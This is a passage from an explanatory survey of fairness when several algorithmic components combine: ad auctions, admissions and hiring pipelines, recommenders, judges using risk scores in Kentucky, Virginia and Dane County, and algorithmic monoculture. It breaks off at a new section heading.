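Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 191 countries. They told the platform to show it to both men and women, but it reached over 20% more men than women. Their explanation is close to what Theorem 1 would suggest. Other advertisers value younger women highly, which makes it more expensive to show them an ad, so an algorithm that looks for the cheapest views will show the ad to more men. The price difference need not be large. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click on Facebook cost about 12 cents for either sex, and women's clicks cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more.

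But price does not fully explain who sees an ad. On Twitter, $31 bought about 52,000 views by men and $46 bought 66,000 by women, according to Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021). More women than men saw the ad, even though women's views cost more there too. In *STEM and teens* (2019), Cecere, Jean and colleagues ran a similar campaign aimed at high school students and found that girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average, although views by girls and boys cost the same.

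*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) tests the price explanation with Facebook job ads that ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and so faced the same competitors. The actual audience was over 72% Black for some ads and as little as 51% Black for others. Something other than competition must have caused this difference, most likely the platform's own prediction of who will respond to which ad. *Into the Unknown* (2026) lists three core causes of skewed delivery: predicted relevance, competition, and differences in how often groups engage with ads.

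There is strong evidence that neutral targeting does not guarantee neutral delivery, but weaker evidence that bidding wars like those in Theorem 1 are the main reason. The platform's relevance model is also a component of the system, and the employer can neither inspect it nor switch it off. The employer's good intentions therefore do little to ensure neutral delivery, whether bidding or the relevance model is the main cause.

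### Unfair-looking parts in a fair whole

The employer could also equalize the outcome on its own. The grocer leaves the space free on 20% of Ana's visits and 80% of Ruth's. If the employer always bids on Ana but only a quarter of the time on Ruth, each sees the job ad on 20% of her visits.

Dwork and Ilvento prove a general version of this. If a rule's designer knows each person's chance of reaching the rule, and no one's chance is zero, the rule can treat the person least likely to reach it as usual and skip each of the others just often enough to cancel their advantage. Their example is a school where students who make the soccer team cannot join the orchestra. If talented athletes seldom reach the orchestra's try-outs, the orchestra can turn away some of the other students without hearing them, so that equally good musicians have equal chances overall.

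The employer's bids would look very unfair if tested in isolation, because they give two equally suited women chances of 1 and 0.25. But making the bids equal would bring back the original unfairness. So if one component fails a fairness metric, that is weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems. The example also complicates the idea that a model can be unfair for a specified use, because the specification has to include what the other components do. If the grocer stopped advertising, the employer's bids would be as unfair as they look in isolation.

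That dependence is the method's main practical weakness, because an employer rarely knows how often a competitor will outbid it, and competitors have no reason to tell it. The method can also equalize chances by lowering them, which helps nobody. If the employer had kept its old bid of 0.5 on Ana and scaled down only its bids on Ruth, both women would have had a chance of 0.10.

*Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019) nevertheless works out such bids for Google's auction, so that advertisers can keep approximate demographic parity without any change to the auction itself. An advertiser would normally do best by bidding what a view is worth to it, but under the parity constraint it can do better by bidding differently. The cost was manageable in the paper's more realistic settings.

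### How parity can hide a subgroup

Aiming for parity between men and women has its own danger, which Dwork and Ilvento illustrate with an example about new mothers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and 40 of the women have just had a baby. Sellers of household goods value new mothers so highly that they outbid the employer for all of them. The employer bids on each person with probability 0.5, so it reaches 50 men but only 30 women.

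The employer notices the gap and raises its chance of bidding on women to five in six. It now reaches 50 of the 60 women without a new baby, and the overall figures for women and men match. The result satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, since everyone in the example is qualified. But still no new mothers see the job ad, a barrier that fathers don't face.

An audit by sex would have found the problem before the correction but would miss it afterwards. Other researchers have proposed checking many subgroups, but that requires data on who belongs to them. An employer may not know which applicants are parents, and in some places cannot legally ask. The household goods sellers, meanwhile, can legitimately target parents. Individual fairness would in principle detect the failure, because it compares a new mother with an equally qualified man.

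### Meta's repair

In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. For each group, the system takes the difference between the group's share of the eligible audience's recent ad views and its share of this ad's views, then adds up the differences and halves the total. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible views but the ad's views split 40% to 60%, the result is 0.1. The settlement calls this number the variance, though statisticians use the word differently. When it is too high, the system raises or lowers bids on the advertiser's behalf.

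Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's system for reducing discrimination switched on for only one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs used to study race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate Meta's target from ads that the system had already corrected, which probably makes the result look better than it is, but the improvement was large.

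The corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. For a hair product ad that Meta's algorithm tends to show to Black women, the correction reduced the number of people reached in both of the compared groups in four of six trials. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone. Imana and colleagues found that another method, which they call budget-splitting, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss therefore came from how Meta built the correction and could have been avoided while still making ad delivery fairer.

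The settlement's metric has two further gaps. It counts views instead of people, so an advertiser could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and get a perfect score. It also counts large and small ads equally. Meta must meet the 10% threshold for race on 81% of the larger housing ads, so it could in theory exempt the biggest 19%, though nobody has shown that it does. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used because no comparable housing data were public, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The choice of what to measure still matters at the system level, because this metric covers the final delivery of ads, as a critic of model-level fairness would want, but can be satisfied without giving more people a chance to see a housing ad.

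### Getting in somewhere

Competition is only one form of composition. A student who applies to several colleges mostly cares whether at least one admits them. Dwork and Ilvento ask whether this combined outcome is fair when each college is fair on its own.

Suppose each college admits one student with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0, and the distance between them permits a gap of 0.1. If both apply to n colleges that decide independently, the first student gets in somewhere with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The second never does. With two colleges the gap is 0.19, and with ten it is 0.65, although no college has exceeded the limit. (If all ten used the same algorithm and gave the same answer, the gap would stay at 0.1.)

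The gap does not always grow. The table shows the gap for three pairs of students, and the column headings give their chances at each individual college.

| Number of colleges | 0.1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

For two colleges and chances p and q, the gap is (p − q)(2 − p − q), which is larger than the original gap whenever p + q is less than 1. If both students have some chance, the gap eventually closes, because each will almost surely get in somewhere after enough applications. But few people apply to that many colleges, and the students with chances of 0.5 and 0.1 remain too far apart for any number of colleges from two to eight.

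Dwork and Ilvento also found that if a set of colleges is jointly fair and gives every student at least an even chance of a place, adding another fair college that also gives every student at least that chance cannot make the set unfair. An analyst can sometimes apply this result to more selective colleges by treating several of them as one.

All this assumes that everyone applies to the same colleges. Students with money for application fees and good advice from their schools apply to more colleges. If two equally able students each have a 0.3 chance at every college, the one who applies to two gets in somewhere with probability 0.51, and the one who applies to eight with probability 0.94. A college can't detect this gap from its own admissions data.

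Group metrics can also err in the other direction: an auditor who looks only at group averages can report new unfairness where individual fairness has improved. Suppose a college admits every member of one group with probability 0.75. In a second group, it admits half the members for certain and the other half with probability 0.5, so the average is also 0.75. If everyone applies to two such colleges that decide independently, the average chance of getting into at least one is 0.94 in the first group and 0.88 in the second. Yet no two people's chances are further apart than they were with one college, and most are closer together.

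### Several hurdles in a row

Other outcomes require a person to succeed at every step. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that has admitted ten equally able students. Two can already pay, five need a quarter of the tuition and three need all of it. The financial aid office has little money, so it offers each student a full package with the same probability, such as 0.4. The aid decision is even-handed on its own, but the two who can pay will attend regardless, while the other eight will each attend with probability 0.4. The admissions office considered ability and the aid office considered its budget, but neither was responsible for whether equally able students could attend.

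Hiring often proceeds in stages, such as a résumé screen followed by a test and an interview. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, trace the study of such pipelines to Amanda Bower and her co-authors, who showed that a sequence of models can violate equal opportunity even if each model satisfies it alone. Avrim Blum and others have since looked for ways to optimize accuracy and fairness over the whole sequence.

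Suppose groups A and B each have 100 qualified applicants. A firm tries both its résumé screen and its written test on all 200, and each step passes 50 people in each group, so each satisfies equal opportunity. But in group A the same 50 people pass both steps, perhaps because both reward the same sort of schooling, while in group B only 25 people pass both. If applicants must pass both steps to reach the interview, half of group A's qualified applicants reach it, compared with a quarter of group B's.

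The firm would have discovered this if it had tried the test only on people who passed the screen, because all 50 of them in group A pass the test but only 25 of 50 in group B do. If every step has equal pass rates among the qualified people who reach it, the rates multiply to the same total for each group, and the whole pipeline satisfies equal opportunity. Individual fairness is harder to preserve. Two candidates with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 at each of two steps have overall chances of 0.81 and 0.25, so the gap between them grows from 0.4 to 0.56. This time, having at least an even chance at each step does not prevent the gap from growing.

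### A fixed number of places

When an employer has a fixed number of jobs, one applicant's result affects the others' chances. Suppose a firm has one vacancy and four equally good applicants, each of whom would pass an interview with probability 0.5. The firm sees them in order, hires the first to pass, and takes the last one if nobody else has passed. Their chances of being hired, in order, are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If an employee's friend hears about the vacancy early and is seen first, the friend is four times as likely to get the job as the applicant seen last, even though the interviewer treats everyone identically.

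Fair components can make an unfair system without anyone intending it. Dwork and Ilvento describe a bank whose loan officers see only a fair assessment of each applicant, with the name hidden. The software happens to sort applications by surname, so if the bank has a limited number of loans to make, applicants named Adams and Alvarez do better than those named Zhang and Zou.

The simplest repair, PermuteThenClassify, puts the applicants in random order and applies a fair rule to each in turn until the places run out. If there are only as many applicants left as places, it accepts them all. In the example, each applicant's chance becomes 0.25. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the method is always fair by taking any two applicants and pairing each possible order with the one in which those two swap positions. They show that across each pair of orders, the two applicants' chances differ by no more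 than the original rule allowed.

Shuffling works poorly if the rule is too strict for the number of places. If the rule approves two people in a hundred and the firm needs thirty, most of the places go to whoever happens to be at the end of the list. A second method, WeightedSampling, avoids this by giving every possible group of the right size a weight equal to the sum of its members' chances under the fair rule. It then draws one group at random in proportion to the weights. With two places and three people whose chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the three possible pairs have weights 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, so the people's chances of selection are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.53. The method is fair as long as the original rule would approve at least one person on average, but it can be slow because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100.

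Both methods require the firm to have all the applications before it decides. Often it must answer each person before the next one arrives, which computer scientists call the online setting. If the order is random and the firm knows how many people will come, it can still use the first method. If someone else controls the order but the firm still knows the number, it can choose the winning positions by lottery in advance, which is fair but no better than picking people blindly.

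If the firm controls neither the order nor the number of applicants, it cannot guarantee a fair selection. Suppose it must fill exactly three places. The third applicant may be the last, so the firm has to accept each of the first three. If a fourth then appears, there is no place for him, however good he is. The first three were certain to be accepted and he is certain to be rejected, which is unfair unless he is as different from them as anyone can be. Dwork and Ilvento argue that letting the firm leave places empty when few people apply does not solve the problem if the pool could be any of many sizes.

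External requirements can make a fair choice impossible even with full information. Suppose a college must fill 100 places and needs half its students to pay full tuition. Its applicants include 50 who can pay and 250 who cannot, and the two groups are equally able. The college must admit all 50 who can pay, which leaves room for one in five of the rest. Under any selection method, at least two equally able applicants will have chances of admission that differ by 0.8 or more.

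### Recommender systems

Many of the largest platforms combine several of these arrangements. Hsu and colleagues, most of whom worked at LinkedIn, describe how a site recommends jobs. A retrieval model first cuts millions of listings to a few hundred or a few thousand. Separate models then predict whether the user will view each remaining listing, click on it or apply. Finally, the site multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and shows the listing with the highest total. The researchers ask how useful the recommendations are to each group of users, so they are studying fairness to users rather than to employers.

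Suppose job J has a 0.5 chance of a click and a 0.1 chance of an application, and job K has the reverse. The models predict these chances perfectly for everyone. The larger group of users cares mostly about finding jobs worth applying for, so it gives applications a weight of 0.8 and clicks 0.2. The smaller group has the opposite weights. If the site uses the larger group's weights, it shows everyone job K, which is worth 0.42 to the larger group but only 0.18 to the smaller group, for whom job J would have been worth 0.42.

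No audit of the prediction models could find this unfairness, since they make no errors. It comes from the weights, which may look like a routine business setting. Separate weights for each group would fix it, but Hsu and colleagues say that sites avoid this because treating users differently by group raises legal concerns about discrimination. They also prove that if the retrieval model finds worse candidates for some users than for others, a gap remains even when every later model is perfect and the weights are right, because later models cannot recommend a job that the retrieval model left out.

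To set the weights, they propose an automated search for settings that combine overall usefulness with equality between groups. On three public datasets and one synthetic one, this produced more equal results than random search or a search for usefulness alone. On one dataset of electronics reviews, its results were slightly less useful than those of random search. These were simulations with invented differences in preference, not tests on LinkedIn's users. They also warn that a system's fairness can't be reduced to a single number.

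### Language models inside larger products

Developers of general-purpose language models, unlike designers of a recommender, usually do not know which models will be combined or what each will be used for. A company may use the same model to summarize résumés, supply text for another model's prompts or check a third model's answers. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that Dwork and Ilvento's result applies here too, so fairness guarantees for two models do not guarantee that a product containing both is fair.

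Their example is a language model that writes instructions for an image generator. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini was producing racially diverse pictures of historical figures, including soldiers and politicians from settings where nearly all of them had been white men. Outsiders could not see how the system turned the user's words into a picture, so they could not tell which part was at fault. The case illustrates how hard it is to locate a fault in a system made of several parts, but it does not demonstrate the theorem, because nobody had shown that the parts were fair on their own.

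Anthis and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and parts of it are easier to accept than others. The résumé screen and the written test would fail in the same way if both were language models, so a model's good score on a bias benchmark doesn't show that a hiring product built on it is fair. Dwork and Ilvento's repairs are harder to apply to language models. They require a defined task, a similarity measure and, for the employer's unequal bids, knowledge of what the other components do. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that developers attach a statement to each rule describing its expected inputs, the order in which they arrive and what will happen to its output. For a model with thousands of uses, this statement would have to be very long or very vague.

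This is a reason not to certify a general-purpose model as fair once and for all, but evaluators can still test a particular product from end to end, as one would test a hiring pipeline by looking at who gets the job. Anthis and colleagues want more such tests, and they want developers to share data on how people use their models so that outsiders can do the testing.

They also think composition could help, because a developer can add a second model to make the first one's output fairer for the case at hand. They think common training methods, which steer a model towards answers that people prefer, already do something like this. They cite a 2023 experiment by Deep Ganguli and colleagues in which simply instructing models to avoid harmful outputs produced impressive results on tests of bias. The obvious risk is that the second model has the same blind spots as the first, or others that its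 developers have not noticed. A correcting model may also look biased when someone tests it alone, as the employer's bids on Ana and Ruth did, so its developers would have to judge it by the output of the whole product.

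## What happens when people decide with a score in hand

In many courts, welfare offices and hiring departments, an official sees a model's score or recommendation and then makes the decision, which can correct the model's output or make it worse. Selbst and colleagues warned, when they described the framing trap, that a guarantee about the score may not hold for the final decision. How far it holds depends on what officials do with the score, which researchers have measured in several American courts.

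### An override is a second decision rule

Suppose a benefits agency scores 1,000 claimants in each of groups A and B for fraud and flags 200 in each group. These flags satisfy demographic parity, but a caseworker reviews each one and may drop it. She drops 10% of the flags in group A and 40% in group B, so the agency investigates 180 people from group A and 120 from group B. Members of group A are 1.5 times as likely as members of group B to be investigated, although the vendor can still accurately report that the score flags both groups at the same rate.

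Write f for the share of people the score flags, o for the share of flags the caseworker drops, and u for the share of unflagged people she investigates anyway. The agency then investigates this share of a group:

f(1 − o) + (1 − f)u

If f is the same in both groups, the gap between them is

f(o_B − o_A) + (1 − f)(u_A − u_B).

The vendor controls only f. In the example, u is zero and the gap is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. Because the score flags a fifth of the claimants, a one-point difference in how often she investigates unflagged people would affect the gap four times as much as a one-point difference in how often she drops flags.

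The caseworker's overrides may still be an improvement. Suppose that 20 of the people flagged in group A and 80 of those flagged in group B are honest, perhaps because the score is less accurate for people with irregular earnings, who are more common in group B. If she drops all of these flags and no others, she will override 10% of the flags in group A and 40% in group B. But she would have the same override rates if each group had 80 honest people among those flagged and she caught all of them in group B but only 20 in group A. That would leave 60 honest members of group A under investigation and none from group B. The agency can't tell which of these happened without knowing who was honest.

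### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Bail judges in Kentucky already had access to a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for anyone whose predicted risk was low or moderate, but judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate of these defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by 4 points. Megan Stevenson's study of the reform found that its effects wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

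Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined judges' bail decisions instead of whether defendants were released. Defendants just below the cut-off for high risk got the lenient recommendation and those just above it did not, so Albright compared the two groups before and after the law took effect. For cases near the cut-off, the lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to set no money bail. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, because some defendants pay money bail and are released anyway.

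The recommendation also changed decisions when the score could have added little to what the judge already knew. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share with no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less from a visible mistake when they follow a recommendation, because if a released defendant commits a crime, they can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation.

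Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, report that early research by Stevenson and Albright found that racial disparities grew after courts adopted pretrial scores, largely because some regions took them up more than others. Before the Kentucky law, judges set no money bail for about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, the gap in these rates would have been 3.3 percentage points, because Black defendants had somewhat higher scores. Judges followed it only some of the time, and the actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

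The recommendation increased lenient bail about half as much for Black defendants as for white defendants, mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it, rather than because individual judges treated the two groups differently. Three-quarters of the difference disappears among defendants who had the same judge. Suppose one judge follows 60% of lenient recommendations and another follows 40%, both regardless of race. If 90% of white defendants but only half of Black defendants come before the first judge, lenient recommendations are followed for 58% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants, even though an audit of either judge would find no disparity.

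### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that judges could divert those with low scores from jail or prison. Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion. To test whether the score influenced judges, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

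Overall incarceration nevertheless did not change relative to that of defendants the policy did not cover. Judges apparently took the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be severe, so harsher sentences for high scorers offset the leniency towards low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

The state designed a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended sentence, but its use reduced sentences for people convicted of rape by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protects them if someone they treat leniently reoffends. That fits Albright's account of Kentucky, though neither study observed judges' motives directly.

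Statewide, the nonviolent score had no detectable effect on racial disparities in sentencing, but the data could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

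The results for age are the best evidence that overrides can protect people. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised their risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the score was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12% on the same comparison. In a simulation where judges always followed the score, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

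Someone who thinks sentencing should only prevent crime would count these overrides as errors, while someone who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would count them as corrections. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

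In Kentucky and Virginia, the researchers had to infer what would have happened without the score. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in criminal justice.

The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Its nine inputs cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court with no payment up front. Court employees calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Researchers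 could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations even in cases where the judge hadn't seen them.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts from the trial's interim data, which readers can use to calculate how often the judge imposed cash bail.

| What the PSA recommended | Cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
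|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation moved the judge towards it, making some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes almost cancelled out. The judge still departed from the PSA in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. If the judge had followed the PSA in every case where it was shown, 35% of those defendants would have been given cash bail instead of 26%. Anyone auditing only the PSA would therefore have studied a considerably harsher policy than the one defendants faced.

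Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. The gender gap may have grown, even though gender is not an input to the score. Without the PSA, 79% of women and 74% of men received signature bonds; with it, 84% of women and 72% of men did, which widened the gap from 5 to 12 percentage points. But the sample included only 400 women, and they call this evidence only suggestive.

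Did the judge decide more accurately with the PSA? The difficulty is that nobody knows how the people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomization gets around this. Let c be the share of defendants who receive cash bail, and m the share who receive a signature bond and then miss court. Let p be the unknown share who would miss court if everybody received a signature bond. Of these people, a share p − m received cash bail, so the judge imposed cash bail unnecessarily on a share c − (p − m). Add the mistaken signature bonds, m, and the total error rate is

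c − p + 2m.

Random assignment makes p the same, apart from chance, whether or not the judge sees the PSA, so p cancels out when the two groups are compared. With the PSA, c was 0.4 percentage points higher and m was 0.2 points higher, so the error rate was about 0.8 points higher, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes or violent crimes either.

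They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had replaced the judge. For missed court dates and violent crime, the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge did with or without its help, mainly because it would have required cash bail from people who didn't need it. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse. In Dane County, the judge's discretion therefore corrected some of the score's mistakes. But these results measure overall accuracy, and a judge can make fewer mistakes in total while making more of them about one group.

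### Biased advice in hiring

People who screen résumés often have none of the advantages of judges, who have legal training, hear arguments from both sides and may have years of experience of similar cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers built racial preferences into some of the recommendations and kept the résumés comparable in quality.

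Participants given no advice or neutral advice chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, participants' final choices did too, in up to 90% of cases. Even participants who thought poorly of the advice were sometimes swayed by it. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand helped modestly, making people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

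Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment, but part of this result may have a simpler explanation. When two candidates are equally good, the employer loses nothing by following the advice, and a participant who sees only a few choices has little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who can look back on hundreds of decisions might notice it, though she might also be in more of a hurry. The experiment is good evidence that adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove a model's bias, but weaker evidence of how often professional recruiters would follow biased advice.

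Accurate advice can also affect groups unequally. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment in which Jennifer Skeem and co-authors gave practising judges hypothetical cases. Risk information widened the gap between the sentences the judges gave poorer and richer defendants, possibly because it brought to mind negative stereotypes about poor people. Even a calibrated score would not prevent this, because the difference arises in how judges interpret it.

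### The case for a consistent score

Defenders of prediction can answer that these studies mostly show what happens when people don't follow the score. In a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could have cut crime by up to 24% and reduced racial disparities without jailing more people. Jurisdictions have seldom tried anything like this. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, the great majority of jurisdictions with pretrial scores treat them as advice, which judges often ignore.

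More information could also plausibly make discretion fairer. Stevenson and Doleac point to hiring research that found employers hired fewer Black applicants when they could not see criminal records, apparently because they used race to guess who had a record. A judge who lacks information about a defendant may guess in the same way. An individual score could replace that guess, even if Black defendants' scores are higher on average.

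Evidence from Kentucky gives some support for consistency, because the gap under full compliance would have been about a third of the gap that followed the law, though still wider than the gap before the law. Evidence from Virginia gives less support, because full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities and would have greatly increased disparities by age.

The simulations also tend to assume that judges and algorithms have the same goal. If a judge releases a young defendant because he seems less blameworthy, a researcher who measures only reoffending will count this as a prediction error and overestimate the benefit of using an algorithm to correct it. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better score for Virginia, but it still explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

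We therefore cannot say in general whether human discretion makes a scored system fairer. In Virginia, judges' discretion protected young defendants but, in some courts, disadvantaged Black defendants. An agency can learn how discretion affects fairness in its own offices only if it records both the recommendation and the decision. Dane County also withheld the recommendation at random, which made it possible to separate the effect of the advice from what the judge would have done anyway.

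### Model, system and society

A court knows what its risk score is for, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model usually cannot foresee who will act on the model's output or how. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses fairness at three levels.

At the model level, an analyst looks for disparities in the output. Speech recognition, for example, makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. At the system level, the analyst looks at what people and organizations do with the output. If a court uses speech recognition for its transcripts, those errors can enter the official record and influence a ruling. At the society level, the analyst looks at the combined effect of many such decisions on who has money, health and power.

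A model's error rates alone don't show whether the whole system is fair. If a clerk checks every transcript against the recording, a transcription model that makes more errors for some groups may do little damage. But even a model with equal error rates across groups may do a great deal of damage if only defendants who can afford a good lawyer get their transcripts corrected.

Raman and colleagues divide the work of studying a system's fairness between providers, who make a model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product or an office's routine. Providers should study how their design choices affect fairness once the model is in use and disclose which deployers they supply, or at least release enough information for outsiders to do that research. Deployers are closer to the people affected, so they should disclose information about their users and how they personalize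 the system, and test it at more than one level. A company can be both provider and deployer, and under the EU's AI Act a deployer that substantially modifies a model may take on a provider's duties too.

Raman and colleagues deliberately set no target for outcomes, such as a minimum impact ratio, because the right target depends on the use. This leaves open what should happen when the disclosed information reveals a problem. They cite a few cases in which audits led organizations to change or suspend a system, but they acknowledge that transparency does not guarantee accountability.

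Disclosure also matters because a deployer sees only its own decisions. An employer can compare a model's recommendations with its recruiters' hiring decisions, but it cannot tell whether the people it turned away found work elsewhere, or whether other employers rejected them based on the same model's recommendations.

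## When many decision-makers use the same algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The analogy is to farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. Later writers extend the term to similar algorithms, such as models that different companies train on the same data. They worry mainly about systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them.

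### What one employer's metrics cannot show

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies are hiring from a pool of ten excellent candidates, and each company wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If no two companies reject the same candidate, everyone gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

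The example extends to groups. Suppose groups A and B each contain ten excellent candidates. All three companies reject the same two people in group A, but each rejects a separate pair in group B. Every company accepts 80% of the excellent candidates in each group, so each satisfies equal opportunity and would pass an audit of that metric. Yet a fifth of group A's excellent candidates have no offers, while all of group B's have at least two. No single company's records can show this, because it depends on whether the companies reject the same people. Similarly, no single college's records could show a student's chance of getting into at least one college.

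Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern, because an applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can try the next. It can become one when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because a single arbitrary judgment can then exclude the applicant from a broad range of opportunities. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes this as a severe bottleneck and suggests that such bottlenecks are likely to become more common, because few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems.

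### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan focused mostly on a different harm, one to employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can have its own reviewers rank the candidates or buy a list from a vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

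Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the others are ordinary. Each firm's reviewers rank her first with probability 0.7 and otherwise overlook her completely. The two sets of reviewers make mistakes independently. The algorithm ranks her first with probability 0.85 and otherwise overlooks her completely. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | The other firm uses its reviewers | The other firm uses the algorithm |
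|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its reviewers | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 0.553 | 0.425 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. The chance that one of them hires the applicant then falls from 0.91 to 0.85, because the second firm now repeats the first firm's mistake, which a separate reviewer could have caught.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must still be better on average than the second person on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Then, however good the firms' own reviewers are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt and that would leave them with worse employees on average.

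### Measuring systemic failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how far failures fall on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the first system's failure rate, and so on. In the three-company example, independent errors would leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the excellent candidates without an offer. The actual share in group A is 20%, so H is 25 for that group, while H is 0 for group B.

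They then tested whether sharing components raises H. Using census and credit data, they trained models for related tasks on either the same records or different records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although error rates were almost identical. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing groups would have missed much of it. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests with images, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models that shared a pretrained base, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

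Toups and colleagues applied the idea to commercial products. On one dataset of spoken commands, three companies' speech recognition systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. The pattern held in all eleven datasets, which also covered text and images. Competition did little to help users whom every product failed. When one company improved its product, only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

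### Four million job applications

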